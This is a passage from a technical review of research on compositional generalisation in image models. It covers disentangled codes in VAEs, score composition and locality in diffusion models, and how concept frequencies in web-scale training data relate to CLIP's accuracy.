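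The researchers also removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true attribute values, which made the code perfectly disentangled. This version is the closest to a generator that is given the attributes to draw. Its pixel errors were smaller, but it still failed to draw the missing squares.

In a further test, the model received two images and had to redraw the first with one attribute from the second. This task requires recombination, and it produced highly disentangled codes. The error here is the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

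| Gap in training | Disentanglement score | Error on seen combinations | Error on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cell | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Block | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The failure on the block is striking because the training data determine the missing squares. A square on the right is a square on the left, minus an ellipse on the left, plus an ellipse on the right. Coverage was also high, at 83%. Sethi and colleagues' diffusion models drew every shape correctly in new positions at only 75% coverage, but the gaps in their training data were scattered at random, so a shape missing from one position had usually appeared nearby. Montero and colleagues conclude that their models relied on overall similarity to training images, which works for a small gap but not for half the canvas. The two studies also used different networks,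 so gap size may not fully explain the different results, but a forecaster should record it along with coverage.

### Encoder errors

A VAE can fail on a new combination because the encoder gives it the wrong code, or because the decoder draws the right code wrongly. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) used the two-image task to train models whose disentanglement scores were typically above 0.95, then checked where the encoder placed the combinations left out of training. For squares on the right of the image in dSprites and blue or purple pills in 3D Shapes, the codes shifted towards those of combinations in the training set. The output usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square.

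So the high scores held only for the combinations the models had trained on. But encoder errors can't fully explain the failures, because the decoder given perfect codes in the 2021 study also failed.

According to *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), Montero and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the models may have struggled to combine attributes that determine the same part of an image, such as shape and colour, because they did not divide the image into its parts. Similarly, in the diffusion experiments, values were harder to combine if the model could not draw one independently of the other.

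### Scores that do not track recombination

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested whether a simple model could predict the attributes of new combinations from the latent code. They trained β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs on a random 10% of the combinations in dSprites and in MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects held by a robot arm. They then froze the networks, fitted linear models to the codes of a few hundred labelled examples, and evaluated the linear models on the other 90% of combinations.

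Increasing β generally raised the disentanglement scores but made the attributes of new combinations harder to read. The best setting was usually β = 0, which removes the pressure towards disentanglement. None of the four common scores tested on dSprites, including DCI and MIG, correlated positively with accuracy on new combinations. The layers just before and after the code were more useful than the code.

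Xu and colleagues had more success with a different bottleneck, in which the encoder converts the image into a sequence of about ten symbols from an invented vocabulary. Features computed from these sequences gave the best accuracy when labels were scarce. But the standard measure of such a language's compositionality did not predict accuracy well either.

This test is easier than its 10% coverage suggests, because each combination in their version of dSprites has 78 neighbours that differ in only one attribute, and a random tenth of the data includes about eight of them on average. Even with so many close examples, the scores failed to identify the better models. However, the test measures recognition rather than generation.

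### How later layers undo the separation

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studied the decoder alone in a task simple enough to trace the failure. The network receives x and y coordinates through separate inputs and has to draw a blurry dot at that position in an N × N image. The training set left out every dot in a central square or in one corner, but each x value and each y value still appeared in other dots.

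The networks failed in the missing region whichever way the researchers encoded the coordinates. They usually drew several dots instead of one, some with the right x and others with the right y, because they were overlaying training images that matched the request in either coordinate instead of drawing a single dot that matched both.

To find out what happened to the separate inputs, the researchers measured how each layer responds to small changes in the coordinates:

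factorization = 1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

Here g_xx and g_yy are the strengths of the responses to x and y, and g_xy is the overlap between them. The score is 1 if the responses don't overlap and 0.5 if they are identical. The score declined gradually from layer to layer, and the layers distorted the missing region most. Minimizing the training error doesn't require later layers to keep x and y apart, and a network can fit the training images by memorizing them.

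Two remedies worked. The first changes the network so that each value of x and each value of y has its own N × N grid of numbers, and training penalizes complicated patterns in these grids. A vertical stripe is simple because it repeats one row, while a scatter of memorized dots is complicated. With the penalties, the grids developed stripes along the two axes, and the network could place dots even in a corner left out of training. Without the penalties, the same network had the lowest error on seen positions and the highest on unseen ones, so the grids alone were not enough.

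The second remedy adds images of single stripes to the training data, each specifying only one coordinate. After training on stripes alone, the network drew a cross in the missing region. After training that also included a small number of dots from elsewhere in the image, it drew only the point where the stripes meet. With dots alone, the number of training images needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as N³. With stripes, about 2N stripes and 7N dots were enough, or 288 images for a 32-pixel canvas.

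Both remedies make the network turn each coordinate into a picture before combining them. Liang, Qian and colleagues call this forced rendering. The remedies are better evidence for the diagnosis than the layer measurements, because they changed the suspected cause and the failure went away. The researchers tested only dots, and it is less clear whether the remedies would work for other attributes. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but it is hard to draw a shape with no size or a rotation with no object.

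### Were the codes really disentangled?

One reply to the negative results is that the scores were wrong. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) shows that the usual scores can assign two attributes to the same number in the code. Suppose a number is always 0 for blue squares, always 1 for yellow circles and random for the other two pairings. It predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy, so a score may assign both attributes to it. The scores also check the numbers one at a time, so they can miss information spread across several. If an object is blue whenever two numbers match and yellow whenever they differ, neither number alone helps predict colour.

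They propose two replacement measures. Single-neuron classification assigns each attribute a different number in the code and measures how well that number alone predicts the attribute. Neuron knockout removes that number and measures how much accuracy falls. In a β-VAE trained on 3D Shapes, knocking out an attribute's own number lowered accuracy from nearly 100% by only 8 percentage points on average, because the code also stored most of the information in its other numbers.

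Mahon and colleagues then removed one pairing of shape and size at a time from training and tested whether a classifier could recognise that pairing from the code. Accuracy correlated at 0.85 with their single-neuron score, compared with 0.57 for MIG and 0.49 for DCI. These correlations depend mainly on 3D Shapes, because accuracy on the other two datasets was close to chance. Even on 3D Shapes, the best model recognised both attributes only about 30% of the time after adjusting for chance. A model trained with labels to store each attribute in its own group of numbers scored zero on new pairings in all three datasets, though it recognised both attributes in more than 95% of ordinary test images.

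They also object that Montero and colleagues judged the representation by the decoder's pictures, which depend on more than the code. That is a fair point about representations, but predicting what a model can generate requires knowing about the decoder too. A better score also wouldn't explain why decoders failed when they received perfectly separated inputs.

### Larger codes

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, argue that one number per attribute is not enough. They converted existing methods to use a list of numbers (a vector) for each attribute and repeated Xu and colleagues' recognition test. On 3D Shapes, they also report results for two other methods, SAE and VCT, which rely more on the network's structure than on a VAE's penalties.

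| Method | DCI: one number | DCI: vector | Accuracy on new combinations: one number | Accuracy on new combinations: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

Vectors improved accuracy in all four cases, but the disentanglement score fell in three. Larger vectors also helped an ordinary autoencoder that was not trained to disentangle, so much of the gain probably comes from the vectors' capacity to hold more information. Among copies of the same vector-based method, those with higher disentanglement scores were better at classifying attributes, but not at estimating attributes with many values, such as viewing angle.

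In the study's most informative experiment, Yang, Wang and colleagues tested artificial codes. The true attribute values gave a DCI of 0.99 and 99% accuracy on new combinations. Mixing them together with a random invertible matrix reduced DCI to 0.18, but accuracy was 100%. When the researchers instead kept the attributes separate but rescaled and shifted the codes of the test images, DCI stayed at 0.99 and accuracy fell to 75%. A high DCI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy on new combinations, even in recognition. The shifted codes resemble the encoder errors in *Lost in Latent Space*, where a model separated the attributes of familiar images but misplaced new combinations.

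### Separate codes in diffusion models

Diffusion models provide the best evidence that a model can both separate attributes and recombine them. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, trained small diffusion models to draw dots and crosses at requested coordinates. To examine how the model represented the coordinates internally, they joined opposite edges of the image, so that each coordinate ran around a circle. A joint code for both circles can fit in three dimensions, like the surface of a doughnut, but coding each circle separately takes four. The model stored x and y in nearly perpendicular directions, as expected if it coded them separately. It also stored different values of x in nearly perpendicular directions, almost as if 15 and 16 were unrelated categories.

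This suggests that such a model can combine coordinates but has trouble filling in values it has never seen. A second experiment supported this. The researchers removed every cross with an x or a y between 13 and 19. When a request had a missing x and a familiar y, the model usually got y right and x wrong. Adding single stripes for all values of both coordinates fixed this for crosses throughout the missing region. For dots, the same method reached up to 70% accuracy, and results were similar with only a fifth of the dots in training. A model trained on stripes alone usually drew only one of the two stripes. These diffusion models therefore needed some combined examples even for crosses, unlike the decoders in the 2025 study.

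Liang, Liu and colleagues did not compare models with more and less separate codes, and they examined the code in a model trained without gaps. Their results therefore don't show that separation caused the success. The later work on forced rendering offers another explanation for why stripes help, since stripes also helped networks whose inputs were already separate.

A study from 2026 changes the operation that combines the parts. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, represent an object as a sum of pairs, each binding a role such as "colour" to a value such as "red":

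O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

The role vectors r are perpendicular, so multiplying O by the vector for "colour" returns only the colour. A network layer built on this operation swapped attributes between objects, after training that left out some combinations, including red squares. It had lower errors on new combinations than ordinary attention or a standard residual layer, even when the researchers added a component that mixed shape and colour. But they supplied the codes by hand, and the layer produced codes rather than pictures, so the experiment doesn't test the stage at which the dot-drawing networks failed.

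### Using a disentanglement score in a forecast

A disentanglement score describes a whole model, so at best it could raise or lower the forecast for every unseen attribute combination by the same amount. The evidence doesn't support even that use, because the positive correlations come from recognition tests, and comparisons of the pictures models produced found no benefit.

For a generator that takes the requested attributes as input, a disentanglement score measured at that input is almost meaningless. Sethi and colleagues' diffusion models had inputs that were disentangled by design, yet they recombined some attributes perfectly and others only rarely. A low score inside the network doesn't reliably predict that recombination will fail either, since features can be linearly factored, with one vector per attribute value, even when every number in the code mixes several attributes.

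A more useful measurement would follow each attribute in the requested combination through the later layers to the image. In a diffusion model, that means examining how each part of the request changes the direction in which the model moves the noisy image.

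## Can the workings of a diffusion model show which combinations it can make?

A diffusion model's score specifies how to change every pixel at each step, so an evaluator can measure what each part of a request contributes before the image is finished. If "blue" and "circle" contribute separately, the model has a way to draw a blue circle even if its training data contained none.

### Adding scores by hand

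Liu and colleagues built a generation method on this idea in 2022. Composable Diffusion runs the network once without a condition and once with each condition, then adds up the differences:

ε̂(x_t, t) = ε(x_t, t) + Σᵢ wᵢ (ε(x_t, t, cᵢ) − ε(x_t, t))

The weights wᵢ set the strength of each condition, and with a single condition the formula is ordinary guidance. The addition follows from probability. If the conditions are independent of each other given the image, then

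p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x | c₁) · p(x | c₂) / p(x)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. This is the same kind of addition as in the energy model, except that the sampler imposes it on the network from outside.

One test used CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes with simple solid objects. Training images contained one to five objects, but each label gave the position of only one. When Liu and colleagues requested one position, 86% of the generated images had an object there. When they requested two, 59% had objects at both, and when they requested three, 31% had objects at all three. The best older method scored 71%, 28% and 7%. Multiplying the accuracies for single positions, as if each succeeded or failed independently, would have predicted 75% for two positions and 65% for three, which is far too high.

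Some failures followed a pattern. A request for a bear in a red forest produced a red bear, and combining a bird with a flower produced a single object with the shape of one and the colours of the other. Liu and colleagues noticed that objects usually merged like this when both belonged in the centre of the image.

### When addition provably works

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, worked out a condition under which adding scores must succeed. Each distribution of images pᵢ comes with a function Πᵢ that extracts the aspect worth keeping, such as the content of a dog photograph or the style of an oil painting. A combined distribution p̂ counts as a success, called a projective composition, if, for every i, Πᵢ(x) has the same distribution whether x comes from p̂ or from pᵢ. The combined images, such as oil paintings of a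 particular dog, may be unlike anything in the original distributions.

The condition, which they call Factorized Conditionals, applies most directly to separate regions of a picture. Each pᵢ may change only its own region Mᵢ and must match a shared background distribution p_b everywhere else. The regions must not overlap, and their contents must vary independently. Then

p_b(x) · Πᵢ [pᵢ(x) / p_b(x)] = p_b(rest of image) · Πᵢ pᵢ(region Mᵢ)

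Here Π means a product, and pᵢ and p_b cancel outside region Mᵢ. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so they cancel at every noise level, and an ordinary sampler that uses the summed scores produces the right images.

An image with only two pixels, left and right, shows how this works. Suppose that at some noise level a pixel's brightness averages 0 where the scene is empty and 2 where there is an object, with a variance of 1. Each pixel's score is then its average minus its current brightness. For a noisy image with both pixels at 0.5, the scores are:

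| | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Object on the left | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Object on the right | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Left + right − empty | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The bottom row is exactly the score of a scene with two objects, although neither condition on its own allows one.

The result changes if we subtract the unconditional distribution instead of the empty scene. Suppose every training image has one object, equally often on the left and on the right. The unconditional score at this point is +0.5 for each pixel, so the sum falls from +1.5 to +0.5. The sum reaches zero when both pixels have a brightness of 1, halfway to an object. This happens because "object on the left" also implies "nothing on the right", and vice versa, so each condition pushes the other's pixel toward empty.

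Bradley and colleagues found the same contrast in CLEVR when they tried to combine up to nine locations:

| Setting | Images for each condition | Background subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One object at a fixed location | Empty scenes | Worked for several objects, then degraded |
| B | One object at a fixed location | One object at a random location | Failed, often with no objects at all |
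| C | One object at a fixed location and up to four elsewhere | One to five objects at random locations | Worked beyond five objects, with flaws at high numbers |

Results degrade in setting A because crowded objects hide and shade each other, which breaks the independence condition. In setting C, the clutter makes the objects nearly independent, since knowing that one is present helps little in predicting the others. This also helps explain why Liu and colleagues' method, which they trained on cluttered scenes, worked at all.

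The discrete affine hull leads to the same conclusions about A and B. If each location is an attribute with the values "object" and "empty", a two-object scene equals the left-object scene plus the right-object scene minus the empty scene, and the weights (1, 1 and −1) add to one. Without the empty scene, any sum of single-object scenes whose weights add to one contains exactly one object in total, so it cannot equal the two-object scene.

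### Colours and other overlapping attributes

The regions can also be colour channels instead of areas of the picture. Bradley and colleagues combined images of yellow objects with images of objects in other colours. This worked for blue, cyan and magenta but not for brown, grey, green or red. A yellow object differs from the grey background mainly in the blue channel, while blue, cyan and magenta objects leave that channel almost unchanged. The same reasoning would explain why red combined only with cyan, since red mainly alters the green and blue channels and cyan mainly alters the red one. These channel differences vary between colour pairs, and an evaluator could compute them from the training images alone.

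Attributes such as style and content affect the same pixels, but they might be separate in some other representation of the image. Bradley and colleagues prove that if any smooth, reversible transformation separates them, the combined distribution is still correct, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a sampler can draw from it. Every pair of colours should combine under this theorem, yet the standard sampler failed on most pairs involving yellow, and more elaborate samplers did no better. In SDXL, a public text-to-image model, adding the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" worked, but adding the scores for a dog and a horse, which both determine the subject, gave odd results.

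Errors in the learned scores cause further failures. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* tests clouds of points for which the addition is mathematically exact. When the target lay among the 10,000 training points, the learned scores left the generated distribution about twice as far from the correct one as exact scores would have. When the target spread far beyond the training points, it was three and a half times as far.

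The study also uses realistic pictures of rooms. A couch and a framed painting occupy different parts of a room, but a couch and a coffee table both take up floor space. When pictures with both objects were common in training, adding scores usually produced a couch with a painting but often failed to produce a couch with a table. A more careful sampler that corrects the mathematical error fixed this failure. When pictures with both objects made up less than 2% of the training images, the couch and painting appeared together only occasionally, the couch and table never did, and the correction no longer helped. These results come from sample images rather than counts, but they suggest that forecasters need to know whether two concepts overlap and how rare their combination is.

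### Requesting both values at once

Users normally give a model one complete request, and the network combines the attributes itself. In *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared this with adding scores by hand in the same network. They trained models on pairs of handwritten digits, left some pairs out, and generated 300 images of each of eight unseen pairs. The diffusion model got at least one digit wrong in 13% of images when they gave it a complete request, and in 7% when they added the scores for the left and right digits. The network could thus recombine digits better than its results on ordinary requests suggested, much like the hidden capabilities that Park and colleagues described.

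The two methods have the most effect at different times. Using the added score for only the first 15% of the steps raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, nearly as much as using it throughout. In a flow-matching model, a related generator that learns a path from noise to image, the best window came slightly later and the gain was at most 1.1 points.

An evaluator could measure the gap between the two scores early in generation and treat a large gap as a warning. Doan and colleagues used the gap only to improve generation. They don't report whether it was larger for the pairs that failed more often, even though the diffusion model's error rate ranged from 2% for two 8s to 25% for a 2 beside an 8. A larger gap also may not matter more, because the diffusion model gained most from an intervention that began at the very start of generation, where Doan and colleagues describe the scores as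 nearly identical.

The errors also depended on the model. Across the eight pairs, the diffusion model's error counts correlated only weakly with the flow-matching model's, at about 0.3. Both models had the same pairs to learn, so a forecast based only on those pairs would miss much of the difference between the models' errors.

### Local conditional scores

A single network could learn to do the addition by itself. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, describes what its score would then look like. In a local conditional score, the direction for pixel i depends on only some of the pixels, Nᵢ, and some of the conditions, Lᵢ:

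s(x | c)ᵢ = ∇ᵢ log p(x_Nᵢ | c_Lᵢ)

For requests that specify locations, Nᵢ is usually a neighbourhood of the pixel and Lᵢ the requested locations nearby.

Bradley proves that this is equivalent to a compositional structure. Suppose each condition cⱼ controls its own region Mⱼ. The distribution splits into independent factors, one for each region and its condition, exactly when the score in each region depends only on that region's pixels and condition. If the distribution factors this way, its logarithm is a sum in which each pixel appears in only one term, so the score in a region depends only on that region's term. Conversely, if changing a pixel in one region never alters the score in another, the mixed second derivative of log p across the two regions is zero. Log p is then a sum of separate terms, and p is a product of factors.

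In the two-pixel example, the left pixel's score is 2 − x_left if the request includes an object on the left and −x_left if it doesn't, whatever happens on the right. A network that has learned this rule for each side can draw both objects without having seen them together.

Bradley measures how local a network is by removing one requested location at a time and recording how much the output changes at every requested location. Conditional locality is the share of the total change that occurs at the removed location. In the example, removing the left request changes the left score by 2 and the right score by 0. Removing the right request changes the right score by 2 and the left score by 0, so locality is (2 + 2) / (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) = 1. If each request affected both sides equally, locality would be 0.5.

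### Drawing more objects than training contained

Bradley tested the theory by training models on CLEVR scenes with a few objects, then asking them for scenes with more. A scene with seven objects is outside the training range if the attribute is the object count, but it is a new combination of values seen in training if each location is an attribute. Each model received the locations as a 16 × 16 grid that marked every object, the same grid with only one object marked, or a list of coordinates in randomly chosen slots. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw.

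| Objects per training image | Grid, all marked | Grid, one marked | List | Grid, one marked, local network | List, local network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | not tested |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | not tested |

The standard is generous. A model passes at a given number if at least half its images have at least that many objects and at least 90% fall no more than two short. By Bradley's own counts, two entries still fail it. The list model is listed at 6 but drew six or more objects in only 40% of images, and its local version is listed at 9 but drew nine or more in only 43%. The general pattern doesn't depend on these entries.

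The grid and list models trained on one to three objects used the same pictures and received the location of every object, yet the grid model reached seven objects and the list model stopped at three. Locality can explain this difference, but reachability can't, because scenes with one and two objects already determine every larger arrangement. At high noise, each location in the grid model responded only to its own request, while locations in the list model, and in the model with one object marked, responded to distant requests or to none. At low noise, the request had little effect in any of the models, and they mostly cleaned up each area based on its surroundings.

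Bradley also compared seven models at three stages of training. Models with greater conditional locality could go further beyond their training range, and in several models locality and this ability increased together during training.

A correlation could have another cause, so Bradley altered the network. The local version handles the image in overlapping patches, each five grid cells wide. For each patch, it receives only the patch's position and the requests inside it, and it keeps only the centre cell of the result. With the same data and labels, the model with one object marked went from handling two objects to handling nine. It failed again when the patches covered the whole image, which suggests that locality made the difference rather than another feature of the new design.

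After training on single-object scenes, the local network generated scenes with as many as five objects, though some objects merged. The training scenes don't determine what a scene with two objects should look like, so the rule for combining objects must have come from the network's design. An evaluator who ran only the connection test on the training data would have predicted that the network would fail.

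These scenes suit the theory unusually well because their objects are nearly independent and the requests specify locations. But the shape and colour of a single object affect the same pixels, so locality in the picture can't be used to predict whether a model can draw a blue circle. When the requests specified colours instead of locations, a model trained on up to five objects drew all seven requested colours in 16 of 64 images.

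### Mixed findings in larger models

Bradley looked for the same structure in SDXL by asking it for a dog, a horse and a cat, from left to right. Each pixel's score depended mainly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But each word had almost the same influence across the image, so "cat" affected the left about as much as the right. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the correct places, as the theory suggests it would.

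For concepts without a location, Bradley examined the network's internal features. If two concepts are separate in some set of features, they should change those features in perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of zero. Bradley compared the changes that 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories caused in SDXL's features. Similarity averaged 0.41 to 0.47 within categories and 0.27 to 0.33 between them. An animal and an art style are therefore more separate than two animals, which fits the common experience that an animal and a style combine more easily.

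However, the evidence is weak. The theory's structure requires zero similarity between categories, and even that would not be sufficient to establish it, but the measured similarities are well above zero. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 in the features, but it was already 1.42 in the finished pixels. Bradley shows examples in which concepts that are more separate combine better, but does not measure success rates across pairs.

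SDXL's training data are also secret, so Bradley repeated the analysis on a model trained on 50 million Flickr images and found ratios of 1.49 to 1.68. A search of the captions found a mural of a cat eating sushi, but nothing like a cow jumping over a candlestick. The model produced some plausible pictures of the cow, so it could make at least one combination that the captions didn't describe.

### Recovering a combination from one picture

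An evaluator can also search a model for an unseen combination without using its request system. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* does this for models that received one label per training combination and so have no label for a new one. The method needs a picture of the combination and works in four steps:

1. It adds noise to the picture at several levels and follows the model's unconditional score uphill to nearby density modes, which are images more probable than any similar image.
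2. It fits a bell-shaped distribution around each mode.
3. It selects three modes that together account for the picture, with different modes accounting for different pixels.
4. It multiplies their distributions and uses the score of the product to guide generation.

On coloured digits, the researchers left out four pairings of digit colour and background colour for all ten digits, 40 combinations in total. They compared the generated images with other real images of the same combination, using a score that balances realism and variety:

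| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar training label | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Random variation around the picture | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Combined modes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Combined modes, with extra training on the results | 76.3% | 24.7% |

For digits, the score clearly contained information about unseen combinations that no single training label could provide. The evidence is less clear for the 23 unseen combinations of facial attributes, because combining modes without further training scored lower than random variation around the picture. The combined modes produced more realistic but less varied faces. The study doesn't check each requested attribute separately, so none of these figures is a joint accuracy.

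The method failed on a background colour far from those in training, which were all dark. When given a pink digit on black, it produced pink digits on black. When it was given a pink digit on white, the modes drifted to dark backgrounds and the generated images broke down into speckled noise. The study describes black as lying between the training colours, but no mixture of brighter colours can give pure black, so the method succeeded at a small extrapolation. The test used only one picture of each kind, so it doesn't show where the limit lies.

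### From explanation to forecast

All these measurements require an evaluator to feed the network chosen noisy images, switch conditions on and off, and read its raw output. Some also require reading its internal features. This is possible for SDXL and other models with public weights, but outsiders can't do it with a commercial system that returns only finished pictures. The measurements don't require the training data, though an evaluator needs it to confirm that a combination is unseen.

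Testing the influence of four requested locations at one noise level takes five runs of the network for each noise sample, while the sampler that Bradley and colleagues used takes 65 runs to make one image. Checking locality would therefore be a way to screen many combinations with little compute. Recovering a combination from density modes takes 10 to 17 minutes per picture on one graphics processor and requires an image of the combination being tested, so it is a poor substitute for generating a few samples.

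None of these studies used its measurements to predict which combinations a model could make. Bradley and colleagues compared locality with success in models whose results they already had, and they compared whole models rather than combinations within one model. But locality can be calculated for each request, unlike a disentanglement score. So can the gap between joint and added scores, the similarity of two concepts' features and the overlap of two colours' channels. To make predictions from any of these measures, researchers would have to relate it to success on some unseen combinations, then predict the results for others before generating them. Repeating this across many models would take a lot of computing time, as each CLEVR model in Bradley and colleagues' study took about 16 hours to train on 32 high-end processors, but a first test needs only one trained model.

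## Do counts of concepts in web-scale training data predict performance?

Counting concepts requires only the training data, unlike measuring a network's scores. An evaluator can count how often "blue" and "circle" appear, separately and together, and use the same counts for every model trained on that data. Most of the evidence that such counts predict performance comes from models that recognise images, with much less from models that generate them.

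### How to count a concept

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched five collections of captioned images for 4,029 concepts, mostly nouns. A program reduced each word in the captions to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" counted as "dog", and recorded which captions contained each concept. For a phrase such as "letter opener", it found the captions that contained both words. A tagging network called RAM++ identified which of the concepts were visible in each image. An image counted towards a concept only if the program found the concept in the caption and RAM++ found it in the image.

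Counting only the words in captions takes much less computation than also tagging the images. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) extracted every word and two-word phrase from the captions of two LAION collections in about four hours. Tagging the images of LAION-400M takes about 2,070 hours on a single GPU.

But captions are unreliable. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, counted people and art styles, and found that on average only 60% of the images whose captions named a given person or style showed it. In Udandarao and colleagues' collections, between 5% and 36% of images had no concept in common with their captions. Counting an image towards a concept only when the caption and the tagger agree removes many of these errors but also discards good examples. For instance, a photograph of a dog on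 a sofa with the caption "Rex at home" counts towards neither "dog" nor "sofa".

A concept's count can be too high if its name has several meanings, as "watch" and "fly" do, and too low if it misses alternative names. Verma and colleagues first found 172 images of the actor Thandiwe Newton, then another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". Counts also depend on which captions are included. According to *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), women make up 40% of the engineers in LAION images whose captions indicate gender, but only 10% in images whose captions, like the prompt "an engineer", don't.

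Counting combinations adds another source of error. The caption "a red car beside a blue house" contains "blue" and "car" but does not describe a blue car. Counting captions that contain both words is a reasonable way to estimate how many images show two objects together, but a poor way to estimate how many show an object with a particular attribute.

### A log-linear link

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the performance of ten versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a list of short texts, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the best match. It recognises images but can't draw them. Its accuracy on a concept followed the approximate rule

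accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

so each tenfold increase in frequency came with a similar gain in accuracy. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models, each trained on a different collection.

| Training images of the concept | 3 million images in total | 12 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 16.5% | 47.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 13.9% | 25.6% | 46.4% |
| 10 to 100 | 20.2% | 32.1% | 50.5% |
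| 100 to 1,000 | 32.9% | 45.7% | 56.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 44.3% | 57.1% | 65.0% |

With the largest collection, accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per tenfold increase in images, averaged over the last four rows. At that rate, a gain of 12 points takes 100 times as many images. A concept with 1,000 images would need another 99,000, and one with 100,000 would need another 9.9 million. These figures are approximate because the individual steps in that column grow from 4 points to 9.

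The link remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near copies don't explain it. However, they compared different concepts within each model instead of varying the frequency of one concept. Their list of rare concepts includes many bird species and aircraft models, which would be hard to tell apart at any frequency. Some of the link may therefore exist because rare concepts tend to be harder, and adding images of a rare concept might help less than the rule suggests.

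A count near zero is also weak evidence that a model will fail. The model trained on 400 million images recognised concepts with a count of zero 47% of the time. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that a CLIP model trained on 15 million images reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of the 29 object classes that appeared fewer than ten times. It recognised a potter's wheel 72% of the time, although the count found only one example in the training data. The count may have missed other examples, or the model may have inferred the meaning from "potter" and "wheel", which would be a form of recombination.

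### Objects that never appeared together

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, applied the same counting method to unseen combinations. They started with two standard test sets of captioned photographs and kept only the samples whose objects had all appeared in training, but never all in the same training sample. Each training collection therefore had its own test set. CLIP passed if it ranked the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, among its top ten choices.

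To predict success, they combined the frequencies of the n objects into a geometric mean:

f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose one object appears in 100,000 training images and another in 1,000. Their geometric mean is 10,000, whereas their ordinary average is 50,500. Adding 9,000 images of the rarer object raises the geometric mean to about 31,600, but adding 9,000 of the common one raises it to only about 10,400. Using the geometric mean assumes that the model needs to recognise every object, so one poorly learned object limits the result.

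CLIP did about as well on unseen combinations as on seen ones when it searched for photographs, and slightly worse when it searched for captions. In every model, success on unseen combinations rose with f_avg. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each set of results, and every fit was significant at p < 0.01. They conclude that CLIP learns objects independently of each other and that the frequencies accurately predict its performance.

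The evidence for a consistent trend is stronger than the evidence for accurate prediction. A significance test shows that a link is unlikely to be due to chance, but even a weak link can pass it when there are many samples. Wiedemer and colleagues fitted the curves to the same results that the curves describe, and they don't report errors on new samples. A forecaster would need those errors to know whether the curve predicts better than a constant forecast.

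The test is also easier than it sounds. A photograph of three objects counts as a new combination even if every pair of them appeared together in training. Some combinations counted as unseen were probably in training images whose captions left out an object. When CLIP searched for captions, between 89% and 98% of the samples qualified as unseen, which Wiedemer and colleagues attribute to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. CLIP can also sometimes find the right photograph from one distinctive object without recognising the rest.

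### Pointwise mutual information

Frequent objects tend to appear together more often simply because there are more images of them. To separate the two effects, Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance:

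PMI(a, b) = ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose "broom" appears 2,000 times in a million captions, while "kitchen" and "rifle" appear 10,000 times each. By chance, "broom" would appear in 20 captions with "kitchen" and 20 with "rifle".

| Pair | Expected by chance | Actual | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
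| Broom and kitchen | 20 | 160 | ln 8 = 2.1 |
| Broom and rifle | 20 | 2 | ln 0.1 = −2.3 |

A PMI of zero means that two words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Qu and Xie add a small constant to the counts before computing PMI for pairs that never appear together.

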